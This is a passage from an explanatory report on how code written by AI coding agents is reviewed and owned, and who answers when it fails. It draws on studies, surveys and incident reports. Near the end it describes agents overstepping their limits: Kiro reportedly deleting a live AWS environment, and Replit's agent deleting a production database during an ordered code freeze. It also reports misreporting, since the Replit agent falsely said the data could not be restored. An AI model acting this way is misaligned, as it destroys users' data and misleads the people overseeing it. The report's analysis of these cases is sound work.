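| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agent-written changes that had an independent review depends on whether the requester counts as a reviewer or as the author. If requesters like Ana count as reviewers, the share is 65.5%, against 48% for human-written changes. If they count as authors, it drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible. Ana can help catch mistakes if she actually reads the code, but she chose the task and wants it finished, and her reading doesn't help Ben or Chidi understand the code.

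The difference in author-only review held when Agarwal and colleagues compared changes within the same projects, so project size can't explain it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports the same tendency in merging. Of the changes that were merged, the submitter did the merging for 77.5% of agent-written ones and 57.6% of human-written ones.

Agents may also get easier work, which needs less review. Gao and colleagues suspect this but didn't test it. Agarwal and colleagues found some support for it in projects that merged changes without review, where developers merged 69% of agents' test changes unreviewed but only 25% of their bug fixes. Developers apparently skip review where they expect little harm. But even the 25% for agents' bug fixes is higher than the rate for any type of human-written change, which ranged from 8% to 14%, so the type of work doesn't fully explain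 why agents' changes get less review.

Another possibility is that people read the code somewhere GitHub doesn't record. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged changes by hand and found no visible exchange of feedback in 79%. Of the 167 that Codex wrote, 165 had none, whereas reviewers had requested or made corrections in 29 of Copilot's 49. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports a median time to decision of under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Fast merges with no visible feedback could come from developers who read the code in Codex's own window and open a pull request only when satisfied, or from developers who don't read it at all.

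Review habits have also changed since AIDev's data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% rate for human-written changes. Most of the drop seems to come from requesters checking their own agents' work, since reviews by other people grew only modestly. Agarwal and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real if more changes are now reviewed, but less thoroughly.

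### What AI and human reviewers write

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that identifiable AIs reviewed 248,641 of 2,830,284 agent-written changes, or 8.8%. In 208,145 of those cases, the reviewer was the same product that wrote the code. These numbers grew more than a hundredfold between the first and third quarters of 2025. The study collected only AI reviews, so people may have reviewed many of these changes as well.

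Agents don't seem to withhold comments when they review their own product's work. Copilot, Devin and Amazon Q each left 58–65% more comments on average when their own product had written the change, though a small number of heavily discussed changes produced most of that gap. A reviewing agent may still miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the change, and comment counts can't show whether it does.

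*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examines what reviewers wrote in 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 projects. Conversations started by a person ran 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code. This is some evidence that reviewers aren't indifferent to agents' code. But the sample excludes reviews without comments, like Ben's, and agents tend to reply, which adds rounds to a conversation even if nobody has read the code more carefully.

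Reviewers also asked agents to explain their changes less often. Requests for the reasons behind a change made up 17% of the conversations that people started about agent-written code, compared with 31% for human-written code. Agents' summaries may have already answered such questions, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking a program what it intended. In the second case, a reviewer could correct an agent's code without learning why it was written that way.

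Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that AI reviewers started ended after the first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggested edits, compared with 56.5% of those from people. More than half of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt were either wrong or addressed problems they fixed another way. These developers weren't following AI advice without thinking, although participants in Tufano's experiment kept most of the issues ChatGPT raised. The adoption rate can't show whether the developers overlooked bugs that the AI also missed.

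A high rejection rate could come from careful reviewers, but also from a disorganised project or from people who closed changes without reading them. Peralta and colleagues examined 353 rejected agent-written changes and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%, such as a failing test or a reviewer's report that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% failed for ordinary reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

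Reviewers may miss duplicated code in the changes that agents write. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents repeated existing code they could have reused significantly more than people did, yet reviewers' comments on the agents' work were more neutral or positive in tone. The paper suggests that reviewers check whether the code works and overlook the duplication. That is plausible, since spotting a duplicate requires knowing code outside the change. But tone is weak evidence for this explanation, because reviewers may just see no reason to get angry with a program.

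### What developers say about their own reviews

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote for them. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up. When reviewing agents' code, 38% relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer, which fits the repository evidence that the developer who requests a change is often the only person who checks it.

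The survey also covers agents' requests for permission to run commands, read password files or connect to outside services. Repositories don't show these requests, and the effects of the actions may never appear in the code. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, so careful code review is evidently a poor guide to whether somebody supervises an agent carefully. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents.

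Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless and suspicious ones. The percentages describe that sample better than they describe developers in general.

LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 82% said developers in their organisations manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. 58% said reviewers grasp the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

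CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, sponsored the survey and stands to gain from some of its findings. For example, 45% of respondents called review capacity their biggest bottleneck, and 47% said their organisations let agents review code that the same agents wrote. The 82% figure is less clearly good for CodeRabbit's business.

That 82% doesn't necessarily conflict with Duma's 84%. The survey covers workplaces in 2026, where managers may insist on a human review, while most of AIDev's changes come from public projects in mid-2025. Respondents may also count reading a change without commenting as a review. People tend to overstate their own good working habits, so the true rate of manual review may well be lower than 82%.

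LeadDev also asked who is accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges. The most common answer, given by 48%, was the person who requested the change. Only 14% named the person who approved it. If colleagues think this way, a reviewer in Ben's position may feel that the change is mostly Ana's responsibility.

### What little is known about private companies

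Most professional software is private, and companies seldom let researchers compare their approval records with what people did. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) is a rare exception. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, and studied the company's own records. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, it merged 263 changes into its main branch, excluding those from a dependency-updating bot, and all of them met this requirement.

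For 71 of them, or 27%, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. In some cases the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and in others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Nobody kept a list, so even Manji can't now say which were which.

Public records miss people who read changes without commenting, and they can also credit people with work that agents did. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found agents or other automation listed as the approver of only 54 public pull requests, 0.24% of those merged. A person had already reviewed the change in 33 of the 54. A count like that would have missed every approval by Bashi AI's agents, because none of them had its own account.

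Written comments are no more reliable as evidence of human review. One of the company's two other engineers described using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews, then checking the findings and deciding what to post. On 14 October, an engineer approved eight linked changes within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Anyone counting comments would take these for thorough human reviews, but the engineer probably didn't read eight changes and write eight reviews in that time. The reviews may still have been sound.

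Both engineers thought review helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or unusual values. One had found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local machine but had passed the automated checks by luck. That engineer often couldn't tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* proposes to address this problem by making AI use visible before a change reaches reviewers. Bashi AI is a very small company, and its lead ran an unusually large number of agents, so the 27% isn't a reliable estimate for other firms.

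### Shared responsibility, reliance or overload

The public records give the least support to shared responsibility among colleagues, because many agent-written changes involved only one person. In the cases Duma and colleagues could compare, people took part in reviews equally often whether an agent or a person had written the code. But none of these studies could detect a reviewer like Ben, who takes part but only skims because he thinks Ana has read the change.

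Reliance on AI is harder to judge. If AI reviewers kept people away, people should take part less often when an AI has commented. In Duma's shared projects, people took part in 37% of the agent-written changes that had AI comments and 17% of those that had none. For human-written changes, the figures were 29% and 32%. An agent's reply to a person also counts as an AI comment, so these figures are not evidence that AI comments draw people in. A requester working alone could also rely heavily on the agent that wrote the code without leaving any sign of it.

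Developers mostly describe overload. In Wu's survey, those who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. So were those who felt pressure to keep up with others. The correlations were weak, at 0.24 and 0.21, and can't show which came first. Overload is an unlikely reason for silence in a typical AIDev project, since Raida and Hou found a median of only one or two agent-written changes in three months. It is a much better explanation for the workplaces in the 2026 surveys than for most of the public projects behind the 84%.

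## Who owns code that an agent wrote

If only the person who asked for a change looked at it, nobody on the team may be able to explain it later. Suppose that three months after the shop corrects the payment key, somebody has to change the retry logic again. If Ana had written the 14 files by hand, that person would ask her. But she had an agent write them, so she may know no more about the code than anyone else, even if her name is on it. Some studies from before agents suggest that software fails less when a few people know each part of it well, though others have found otherwise. Nearly all of these studies inferred who knew the code from records of who wrote it, which are a much poorer guide when agents write the code.

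### What ownership used to combine

Developers use the word "ownership" for many things. A literature review cited in *A Mosaic of Perspectives* (2025) found 28 definitions. For Ana's change, it helps to distinguish who wrote the code, who understands it, who has to maintain it, and who is named in the record.

When people wrote code by hand, the author normally understood it, was named in the record and was the obvious person to ask for repairs. At the shop, the agent wrote the 14 files, and possibly nobody understands the new payment key, which the payments team has to maintain. The record lists Ben as the approver, Ana as the person who merged the change, and either Ana or the agent as the author, depending on which product Ana used. A colleague looking for the owner could reasonably settle on the agent, the payments team, Ben or Ana, or find no owner.

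Even before coding agents, teams ended up responsible for code that none of their members could explain, because the people who understood it had changed jobs. That usually took years, but when an agent writes the code, it can happen on the day the team merges it.

Developers can also feel that code is theirs, which psychologists call psychological ownership. According to *A Mosaic of Perspectives*, developers feel this more strongly about their team's code when they understand the system's context, have contributed to the code, think it is good, believe the product meets its users' needs and belong to a close-knit team. Using an agent directly threatens only their understanding and their contribution. Ana could therefore still feel proud of the payment service and responsible for it while becoming less able to repair it.

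### What ownership predicted before agents

The best-known research on code ownership is by Bird and colleagues (2011), who studied Windows Vista and Windows 7 at Microsoft. They classed developers who had made more than 5% of the commits to a component as its major contributors, and those who had made fewer as its minor contributors. Components with many minor contributors had more failures before and after release. Components had fewer failures when the top contributor had made a larger share of the commits, but that link was weaker.

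A plausible explanation is that people who rarely work on a component don't know its unwritten assumptions, such as the rule that every attempt at a payment must use the same key. *Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* (2023) also mentions Bird's finding that minor contributors to one component were often major contributors to a related one. This fits the explanation, since they may have been making a quick edit to somebody else's code because their own depended on it. But a difficult or important component might also attract many contributors and fail more often for reasons unrelated to ownership.

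Later studies gave mixed results. According to *Governing the Commons* (2024), Foucault and colleagues (2015) looked at seven open-source projects and confirmed that ownership was related to quality, but it mattered less than simpler measures, such as how many lines a module had or how often people had changed it. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (2024) repeated the analysis at Brightsquid, a software company, and found that a larger number of minor contributors did not necessarily mean worse code, and that ownership was little help in predicting quality. The paper suggests that the results differed from those for Windows because Brightsquid was experimenting with a changing product, while the Windows team was refining an established one.

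Rahman and Devanbu even found that buggy code was more likely to have a single author. *Code Ownership* (2024) suggests that such contradictions may arise because some researchers measure ownership by commits and others by lines. Both groups use authorship as a stand-in for knowledge. It was never a precise stand-in, but it was a reasonable one when writing code required some understanding of it.

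*U Owns the Code That Changes* (2023) examined companies' private code and found that developers mostly edited files they had written either almost entirely or hardly at all. In low-quality files, most edits came from people who owned little of the file, who also took longer to resolve issues there. The study doesn't show whether a lack of owners made the files worse or owners left because the files were bad. This pattern may matter more once agents make it easy to edit unfamiliar code. An agent might help an outsider work faster in a low-quality file, but it could also let them finish without learning why the file is so hard to change. In public projects, many AI-assisted changes from people who had owned no code were merged without comment from anyone else.

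### Whether anyone can know code that nobody typed

Typing the code might not matter in itself if Bird's result depended on knowledge, but it did force the author to make decisions. To change the payment key by hand, Ana would have had to find where the program creates it and decide whether to create it once or at every attempt. An agent can make that decision without her noticing.

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, examined what four developers wrote about their work with agents in 2025. All four had strong reputations before agents existed and said they were not affiliated with the companies that sell agents. The researchers conclude that all four kept full responsibility for the results, but the developers differed in how much of the code they thought they had to know.

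Armin Ronacher reviewed every line of agent-written code and judged it as if he had written it himself. He described asking an agent for a rate limiter, a component that restricts how many requests a program accepts. The rate limiter worked, but it stored its data badly and lacked jitter, the small random delays that stop many programs from retrying at the same moment. Ronacher thought someone who knew rate limiters could easily fix this, but that it was dangerous for someone who didn't. In this case, his general knowledge of rate limiters protected the project, and he could have had that knowledge without writing any of this code.

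Mitchell Hashimoto sometimes let an agent attempt a bug that he couldn't solve. If it succeeded, he studied the solution, and if he still didn't understand it, he removed it. Simon Willison put more weight on proof that a change works. He wanted developers to see for themselves that the code worked and to add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. Under Willison's rule, Ana would have caught the double charges only if she had thought to simulate a lost confirmation, whereas under Hashimoto's she would have had to ask what the payment key was for.

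Only Peter Steinberger wrote that he no longer read most of the code. He watched it stream past, sometimes looked at the important parts, and relied on knowing where the components were and how the system fitted together. Ververs and colleagues interpret this as owning the outcome at the level of the whole system. That reading is generous, because the passages they quote show him thinking hard about design but don't show him answering to anyone for a failure. His approach is still coherent, particularly for someone who works alone, as he did. But Ana could know exactly how the shop, the bank and the network exchange messages and still miss an edit that creates the key in the wrong place, and she would have colleagues who needed her to explain it.

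Ververs and colleagues then surveyed developers in August and September 2026, asking who should do each of 19 tasks. The table shows how the 171 respondents who used agents answered for the tasks closest to ownership.

| Task | Wholly or mainly the person | Both about equally | Wholly or mainly the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
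| Understanding the subject or an unfamiliar codebase | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Tracing how parts of the code work | 7% | 23% | 70% |

Most of these developers (86%) wanted a person to make the final judgement, but many (36%) would give the agent most of the reviewing that informs it, so at least 22% chose both. Almost all respondents also agreed that developers must be accountable for an agent's mistakes. Some developers therefore hold people accountable for the agent's work but would still leave most of the reviewing to the agent.

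The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and their own contacts, and 63% of those who gave a country worked in Germany. The questions were about who should do a task, so the answers are preferences. Actual habits could be less careful, as answers to Wu's survey suggest.

One respondent feared losing necessary knowledge of the product and found that reading the agent's code soon became boring, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works". Another had the agent build a prototype, then questioned it until the code made sense. This gave the second respondent another way to learn what developers used to learn by writing the code themselves. Agents may even make that learning easier than before. Willison found that a model could explain part of an existing system in a minute or two, quicker than waiting for a busy colleague. But an explanation of what the code does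 may not include why somebody wanted it that way, especially if nobody made that decision consciously.

Researchers have begun to measure the effect on understanding. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, cites two studies from 2025. Qiao and colleagues describe a "comprehension-performance gap" among programmers who used generative AI on existing code, and Borg and colleagues investigated how AI assistants affect the maintainability of software. One would expect such a gap if AI helps people finish a task more than it helps them understand the code. A researcher could test how much this matters to a team like Ana's by having developers write some changes by hand and request others from an agent, then asking them a month later to explain and repair both.

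### What reviewers want from the person behind a change

Reviewers can't see how well Ana understands the code, so they look for signs that she does. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also asked its 239 survey respondents to select one or more conditions they required before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change.

| Condition for starting a review of an AI-written change | Respondents |
|---|---|
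| Automated checks or tests pass first | 66.5% |
| The description is clear about what the change is for | 56.9% |
| There is evidence that a known person will maintain the code | 41.8% |
| Somebody has explicitly stated that they own it | 32.2% |
| The same conditions as for any other change | 19.2% |

Many reviewers cared about ownership, but more asked for passing tests than for a maintainer. Ana's change would have met the most common condition because it passed every check. The shop would have done better to follow one respondent's rule that a mostly AI-generated change isn't ready for review if no person can explain or maintain it.

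Reviewers also reported why they postponed or skipped reviews. The most common reason, at 64.9%, was a vague, generic description that seemed AI-generated. About half put off very large changes that the author hadn't divided up, and the same share put off changes to the program's behaviour that came without tests. Unfamiliar code with no explanation was a reason for 46.4%. Most of these faults can also occur in changes written by hand, but a polished description is now weaker evidence that its author thought about the problem, because an agent can produce one in seconds.

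This may be why respondents paid more attention to what people did during the review. When a newcomer submitted an AI-written change, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to the first feedback, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. The paper argues that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change. That is probably still true in a live conversation, but in a written review, a newcomer could paste the reviewer's question into the agent and send back its answer.

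*Who Pays the Review Cost?* uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to reviewers when a change looks complete but its purpose, scope, testing or ownership is unresolved. The term is modelled on technical debt, the future work that developers create when they take a shortcut in the code. Reviewability debt has to be dealt with sooner, and by someone other than the person who created it. In one respondent's example, AI saves the author ten minutes but takes up an hour of the reviewer's time.

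At the shop, Ben could have worked out what the new key did and become the person who understood it. He approved the change without doing so, which left that work for whoever next had to deal with the payment service. Other reviewers tried to understand changes by asking repeated questions, or protected themselves by giving less help. Some respondents said that when they saw little human effort behind a change, they stopped teaching and merely audited it. Newcomers who rely heavily on agents may therefore get less of the guidance that would help them become owners.

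Reviewability debt is a useful description, but nobody has measured it in hours or linked it to later faults. The idea comes from what the paper's respondents wrote, and several of the questions they answered specifically mentioned low-effort AI submissions, which may have encouraged complaints about them. The debt also depends on the type of change. For code that affects security, only 8.4% of respondents were likely to accept a human-written change without further explanation, compared with 5.4% for an AI-written one. Reviewers with those standards would have asked for an explanation of any risky change, whoever wrote it.

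### Whose name goes on the commit

A colleague who wants to know why a line of code exists usually starts with the record of who last changed it. Farrag and Saber studied what such records contain when an agent makes the change. They collected 121 documents (107 distinct), including product documentation for four agents, descriptions of GitHub's controls, and 18 policy documents from seven suppliers.

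The study followed a code change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event, it examined five dimensions: authority (who may act), execution (who acted and under whose name), verification (who has to check the work and whether the software holds it back until they do), consequence (whom the supplier's terms make responsible) and record (what evidence remains).

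Any colleague with permission to approve, except Ana, could have approved the change, and Ben did so under his own name. GitHub could block the change until someone approved it, but couldn't make that person read it. The agent's supplier considered the shop responsible for the consequences, and the record of Ben's approval remained.

The four agents differ most visibly in how they attribute a commit.

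| Agent | Attribution in the supplier's documentation |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent is the author, and the person who assigned the task is the co-author |
| Devin | The author is Devin's bot account |
| Claude Code | The model appears as a co-author by default, but users can remove this |
| Cursor | A badge confirms that the commit came from Cursor, but the documentation doesn't specify whether the person or the agent is the author |

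Copilot and Claude Code put the person and the machine in opposite roles. Claude Code can also reply to reviewers from the person's own GitHub account, where only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote the reply. Commits have no common format for naming an agent, so a team that uses several may need its own convention.

Measures of ownership based on share of commits, like Bird's, depend on whom the record names as the author. Suppose Ana wrote 60 of a payment service's 100 commits by hand and then had an agent make another 100. If the record names her as the author of the new commits, her share rises from 60% to 80%. If it names the agent, her share falls to 30%. She knows the same amount about the code in both cases. Counting co-authors too would credit Ana with understanding code she may never have read.

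The terms leave the check to the user, but the suppliers' documentation describes no record that anyone carried it out. GitHub's audit log, which administrators can search back up to 180 days, lists an approval and a comment-only review as the same kind of event. The pull request normally still shows who approved a change, so Farrag and Saber go too far when they argue that after seven months nobody can establish this from the published record. But they are right that the pull request doesn't show what the approver checked. GitHub's automations for sorting issues give a reason for every action they take, yet Ben can approve a change to the payment system without giving one.

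Whether better records would help is debatable, because reading code leaves no natural trace and a ticked box would be weak evidence that anyone had read it. Farrag and Saber acknowledge this objection, and they don't claim that the missing record has harmed anyone. Their claims about gaps in suppliers' documentation also call for caution, since later readers found the supposedly missing item in five of the original eight cases. For the claim about checks, two people read the suppliers' pages in full, which makes it more reliable than a keyword search would be.

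### What the suppliers' contracts leave to the customer

In a contract, owning code means holding the legal rights to it. Treude compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Suppliers typically gave users any rights the suppliers might have in the output, and made users responsible for its correctness and legality. Under OpenAI's terms, for example, users own the output and must evaluate its accuracy, with human review where appropriate.

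The suppliers differed in how much risk they kept. Anthropic's consumer terms limited its total liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the customer had paid. Replit required users to cover any loss it suffered from their use of its platform. OpenAI offered business customers some protection against legal claims over the output, but not if they had ignored or switched off the relevant safety features. In most cases, the shop could therefore expect little help from its supplier with the cost of the double charges.

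Treude points out that these contracts treat delegating work to an agent as simply using a tool. That made sense when a developer accepted or rejected a few suggested lines at a time. It fits less well when an agent plans a change and edits 14 files by itself, because users are responsible for decisions they may not know about. Suppliers can reply that nobody has to merge the result, which is reasonable as long as the customer can realistically check what it merges.

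The contracts give no guidance on when that check should happen. Farrag and Saber searched all 18 policy documents for words naming their nine events and found 70 uses, none of which referred to a step in software development. "Assignment", for instance, meant transferring the agreement or a licence to another party, and "approval" could mean consent to a legal settlement.

Contracts from a single supplier can also differ. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output before using it. The three GitHub documents for large business customers that Farrag and Saber read don't explicitly state this duty, so an engineer at a large company could read all three without learning that anyone was supposed to check the code. The law may impose the duty anyway, and GitHub also refers these customers to Microsoft terms that the study didn't cover.

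The clearest mismatch between terms and product is at Cursor. Under its August 2026 terms, users agree that they are responsible for evaluating the use of any suggestion and bear the risks. Cursor also sells a feature that estimates a pull request's risk and can approve it if the risk is below a limit the customer sets. The feature withholds approval when an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs a person's attention, and Cursor's documentation warns that it doesn't replace a full code review. But when a change is rated low-risk and the AI reviewer has reported no such problem, the feature performs an evaluation that the terms make the user's responsibility.

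On an ordinary reading of the contract, a customer can without contradiction let Cursor evaluate a change and remain responsible for the evaluation, just as a company that hires an accountant is still responsible for its tax return. Farrag and Saber accept this reading, but they worry that the approval looks the same whether a person or the product judged the change, so nobody can tell from the approval whether the customer evaluated anything.

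Cursor's automations make the approver harder to identify. According to Cursor's documentation, an automation runs with the access of the person who configured it until the team takes it over, and then uses a shared team account. GitHub's log has a field for marking agents, but the documentation doesn't make clear whether the field would mark that shared account. Bashi AI had a similar problem when its agents approved changes through Manji's account.

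If Ana's shop had used this feature, the feature might have approved her change as low-risk, since she had only asked for a higher retry limit. Cursor's terms would then have made the customer responsible for evaluating the new payment key. The customer is normally the company, so the shop would still have had to decide whether Ana, the payments team or whoever had set the risk limit should do the evaluation.

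## Who answers when an agent's change fails in production

The alarm wakes Chidi at 3 a.m., no matter who at the shop should have evaluated the payment key. He has to stop the double charges, and by morning his colleagues may ask why it took him so long. One theory predicts that people in his position will be blamed for failures they could hardly have prevented. According to another, nobody can fairly be blamed. The best-documented incidents fit neither theory neatly. Companies and their critics argued over whether to blame a person or the AI, but the most useful fixes limited what an agent or engineer could do unchecked.

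### What on-call practice assumes about knowledge

An on-call engineer can often undo a change without understanding it, unless the new version has already stored data in a form the old one can't read. For anything beyond undoing the change, Chidi needs somebody who knows what the 14 edits did. Teams with on-call duty assume that such a person exists and will answer the phone. If Ana never read the edits, he can wake her, but she can tell him only what she asked the agent to do.

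Many companies also follow the principle "you build it, you run it", which Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, described in a 2006 interview. The team that builds a service operates it, rather than handing it to a separate department. This gives the team a reason to build carefully, because its own members lose sleep when the service breaks, and it means they already know the code they have to fix. The incentive mostly remains when agents write the code, although Ana slept through this failure because Chidi was on call. But the team will know the code only if somebody has learned what the agent built.

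In a blameless postmortem, the team asks why each person's actions made sense at the time, which assumes that people can explain their choices. Ben can say that the bot's two comments reassured him. Ana may be unable to say why the payment key changed, because she never decided to change it. The agent can give a reason if asked, but that reason may be a plausible guess. A saved log of its session would be better evidence, since it could show Ana's instructions, the files the agent opened and the commands it ran. A postmortem based on such a log might also be more accurate than one based on tired people's memories.

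Blaming the agent can end an investigation as early as blaming "human error" does, before anyone asks why no test simulated a lost confirmation. It may still seem harmless, because the agent has no job to lose.

### Too much blame for one person, or none for anyone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the danger for people like Chidi in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on operators whose instruments had misled them.

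The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about the opposite outcome. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they knew enough about it and had enough control over it. If a machine learns as it operates, its maker and its user may both be unable to predict its behaviour, and Matthias thinks it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

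Elish's theory predicts that people will settle on a culprit too quickly, while Matthias's predicts that an honest search for one will fail. Both could happen after the same incident. If nobody deserves the blame but customers or managers insist on an explanation, it is convenient to blame the person closest to the failure.

At the shop, Chidi is the most likely to end up in a moral crumple zone. His name is on the incident record, and every minute he spends searching through the day's changes counts towards his response time. A fair postmortem could examine his response, for instance if he ignored the page for 20 minutes, but he had no part in causing the double charges.

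Ben is a harder case because he had the power to stop the change. If he simply didn't use that power, it would be fair to criticise him. But if a manager was pressing him to clear an impossible queue, blaming him would protect whoever set that workload.

Matthias's argument applies less easily to the shop. Nobody could have predicted exactly how the agent would edit the 14 files, but Ana could read the edits before she merged them. His argument is stronger when an agent acts directly on a running system and nobody sees the action before it takes effect. Even then, people who let an agent delete things can foresee that it might delete the wrong thing.

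### Kiro and the AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, a tool that shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, their spending stopped working in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* puts the outage at about 13 hours. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing Amazon employees, that the outage happened after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, Kiro was working autonomously when it ran into a problem and responded by deleting and recreating the environment.

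Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson said Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that users configure what it can do. So the engineer could probably have stopped the deletion by requiring authorisation first. A second reviewer, or whoever set up the engineer's permissions, might also have stopped it.

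In a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. But a senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times*, as quoted by The Decoder, that there had been at least two outages in which engineers let an agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that these were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

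The two accounts of the December interruption conflict less than they seem to. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change, and the employee also complained about letting an agent act unchecked. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment. But a person might have hesitated before deleting something customers were using, so the agent may have made the deletion more likely.

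The phrase "user error" protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells, as Elish's theory would predict. However, the user who erred may have been whoever configured the permissions, and Amazon neither named anyone nor announced a punishment. It also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* reports that even Kiro users at Amazon hadn't always had colleagues review Kiro's output. Amazon says it reviews incidents like this one even if customers hardly notice them, and that no customer asked about this one.

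### Amazon's shopping site and the disputed sign-off rule

Three weeks after that dispute, Amazon was arguing about AI again. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, summarises *Financial Times* reporting that the company's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one in which customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document for a 10 March meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting.

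Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved the tool, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed an "engineering team user error" to have a broader impact than it should have. It also said the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first report.

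Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked this distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice. Amazon has a point, since an engineer who read the wiki directly could have made the same mistake. But someone who opens an old page may notice its date, which an AI tool's answer can leave out. The engineer could have checked the advice, and whoever maintained the wiki could have corrected or removed the page. Amazon's wording attributes the error to the engineering team, though the company also admits that its systems should have contained the damage.

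The incidents became known for a rule that Amazon says it never introduced. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Roytburg, citing CNBC, writes that Dave Treadwell, the executive who ran the meeting, acknowledged in a note that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. Treadwell also announced "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the site.

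These accounts could be compatible if the friction applied to risky deployments whether a person or an AI had written the code, or if Amazon considered the sign-off rule but didn't adopt it. The only changes Amazon confirmed in its statement were that it had addressed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

Amazon had also encouraged its engineers to use AI, which makes "user error" a less comfortable explanation. In October 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) published a memo admitting that Amazon had sometimes measured AI use, such as tool adoption, instead of results. The memo calls such measures deeply flawed but says they have so far correlated well with the results that matter. If a company rewards engineers for using a tool and then blames them when the tool's advice is wrong, the engineers bear a risk that the company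 encouraged them to take. There is no evidence that Amazon treated this engineer that way.

According to the memo, engineers should instead be measured by long-term outcomes. Under that standard, it wouldn't matter whether Ana or an agent typed the faulty line. But by the memo's own account, such outcomes can take a long time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends. By the time a change fails, the person who requested it may have moved to another team.

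### The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Replit is a platform whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an application without a developer. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about as many companies.

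The agent could do this because the application used one database for both testing and real data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions in a chat, and Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Afterwards the agent wrongly told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025).

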